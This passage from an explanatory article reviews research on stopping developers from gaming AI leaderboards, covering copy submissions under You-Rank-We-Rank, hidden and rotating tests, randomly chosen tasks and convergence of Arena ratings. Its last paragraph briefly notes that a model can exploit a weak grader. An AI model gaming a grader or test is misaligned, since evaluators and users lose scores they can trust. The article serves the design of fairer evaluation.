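Arena rated two identical Cohere models at 1052 and 1069. Under the usual rules, Cohere could point to the 1069. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it would have had to list one copy first without knowing which would get the higher rating. Its best rating would be 1069 if it had listed that copy first, and 1052 otherwise, because the site would cut the 1069 to 1052. Entering two copies would therefore give Cohere the same chances as entering the model once.

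Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a company gains almost nothing from entering copies. In the simulations the average benefit was close to zero, though a few models still gained up to about two places because a new entrant slightly changes everyone's ratings. If companies rank their models correctly, the caps also never increase the largest error in the ratings. The site doesn't have to detect copies or inspect model weights.

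The rule gives a company a reason to misreport when its models compete in different categories. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model. The closed model has no chance of coming first overall, but the open one could lead the open-weight category, where its closest rival is rated 1200. Based on the votes, the open model is rated 1205 and the closed one, by bad luck, 1190. If the company has truthfully listed the closed model first, the cap lowers the open model's rating to 1190 and it loses the category. The company could have prevented this by listing the open model first, and would have lost little by doing so. If many companies did this, the caps would lower the ratings of better models, and more votes would not correct the error.

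Hays and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage. The site could apply a cap only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that a false ranking stops mattering once there are enough votes. Or it could apply the caps separately within each category. The closed model would then have no effect on the open-weight category, and a company that enters each model once would do best by telling the truth. But two models might appear in opposite orders in different categories, which could confuse users.

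A company may also not know which of its models is better. The simulated rankings stayed more accurate than the usual ones when companies made moderate mistakes in ordering their models, but very poor orderings made the rankings worse. Private testing could help companies order their models, provided that the site collects new votes for the public score.

The proofs assume that companies submit all their models at once, but Arena accepts models at any time. A company could enter a copy, see how it does, and then enter another listed above it, repeating this until one scored well by chance. Arena would need to restrict such changes and stop companies from entering copies under another name.

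### Hidden and rotating tests

Copies and format training both work even when the test questions are secret. Hiding the questions or replacing them regularly stops models from relying on memorised answers, but developers can still learn what kind of question to expect, much as outsiders worked out lenders' secret scoring rules. An evaluator that tests a closed model on the company's servers must send the questions to the company, so it needs an assurance that the company won't keep them.

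Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, propose hiding the choice of tasks as well. Suppose an evaluator has tests for 8 subjects, while a developer thinks any of 20 might come up. If the evaluator publishes its list, the developer trains only for those 8. If it keeps the list secret and picks a subject at random, the developer has reason to train for all 20, including the 12 that the evaluator cannot test. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published list cannot create an incentive to work on the subjects it leaves out.

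This works only if the developer's guesses about the test are broad and roughly match what matters to society. A developer who expects the usual mathematics and coding questions will prepare for those. Its guesses also improve each time the evaluator publishes results. In Truong and colleagues' model, the upper limit on the harm from narrow preparation grows in proportion to

tasks revealed so far / (tasks revealed so far + all possible tasks)

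With 400 possible tasks, an evaluator that reveals 8 a month reaches 17 percent of the maximum after ten months, compared with 44 percent for one that reveals 32 a month. But testing on 8 tasks instead of 32 roughly doubles the standard error of each score, which makes the ranking noisier.

The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task it had missed, for example by following up users' reports of failures. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kinds isn't enough, because the developer is learning which kinds the evaluator uses. The faster the evaluator adds new kinds, the more it can reveal at a time. Truong and colleagues find the worst results when an evaluator publishes everything and updates rarely, which they say is the default for many benchmarks. Adopting new tasks takes work even when plenty exist. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five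 years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

Secrecy also makes a score harder for outsiders to check, and a hidden test may measure something different from the public one. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. They compared fully public benchmarks with fully hidden ones that weighted skills somewhat differently. When AI models made the companies' decisions, hiding the tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three.

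Clinical reasoning was one of the three. The public test mostly rewarded medical knowledge, while the hidden one gave more credit to general reasoning, in which the simulated companies were stronger, so scores rose even though the models served clinical customers no better. When the hidden tests used the same weights as the public ones, the pattern was no longer consistent.

The simulation provides less evidence about incentives than the comparison suggests. In runs where simple rules made the companies' decisions, at least 93 percent of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from companies changing what they worked on. Dave and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses and did not test companies that deliberately aimed at the hidden weights. The fairly narrow practical lesson is that before hiding a test, an evaluator should use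 some existing models to check that the hidden questions reward the same mix of skills.

### Do leaderboards make models alike?

A shared test could also push every developer towards the same product. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show that ranking models by win rate can lead developers to make them more alike, which hurts customers who pick different models for different tasks. They propose a weighted win rate that gives more credit for higher-quality answers, and prove that it improves developers' incentives to specialise.

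The ordinary mean win rate defends against cheating by ignoring the size of each win, and the proposal may weaken that defence. If better answers earn extra credit, very high scores on a few tasks could again put a model ahead of its rivals. An evaluator would have to decide whether cheating or lost variety is the greater concern.

So far, models seem to be getting closer in quality without becoming interchangeable. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analysed Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. From July 2024 onwards, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and its advantage over the 50th by 66 percent. Developers improved most where they were behind. A 10-point larger gap to the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

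Even so, some strengths and weaknesses persisted. The researchers adjusted the ratings for each developer's overall quality and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer then stayed either relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, consistently did better in creative writing than its overall rating would suggest. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so they may not last.

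Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and developers could have caught up by copying each other's methods or hiring each other's staff. Whatever the cause, the crowding matters for Chen and colleagues' result, because overtaking a close neighbour in the ranking takes less effort, so an evaluator needs more shared training to make it not worth the effort. Persistent strengths are also a reason to publish separate rankings for different kinds of work, since a single ranking hides them.

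### What each protocol stops

The evidence for these protocols comes from proofs, training experiments and simulations. It shows what should happen if companies respond as modeled, but none of these studies tested companies' responses by changing the rules of a live leaderboard.

| Protocol | What it makes unprofitable | Main cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune-before-test | Practising the test's type of question | Computing power and practice data; the score describes a tuned model | Developers, by giving access for training |
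| You-Rank-We-Rank | Entering copies of a model | Errors if companies misreport or don't know the right order | Companies, by ranking their models before the votes come in |
| Hidden or rotating questions | Memorising answers | Writing new questions; outsiders can't easily check scores | Developers of closed models, by not keeping the questions |
| Randomly chosen tasks, with regular additions | Preparing only for a known list | Noisier scores; finding what the test misses | Users, by reporting failures |

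An evaluator can combine several of these protocols. If the models have downloadable weights, it could train them all on the same public practice set and then test them on new questions, which would deal with both format training and memorised answers. Developers of closed models are less likely to allow this training, but the evaluator could still use new questions and change which tasks it includes. A site that relies on votes could adopt You-Rank-We-Rank without access to the models, although companies could still tune their models to the voters' tastes.

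None of these protocols would have dealt with Meta's special version of Llama 4, because that requires the evaluator to test the released model. They also don't fix a weak grader, which a model can exploit even on a question it has never seen.
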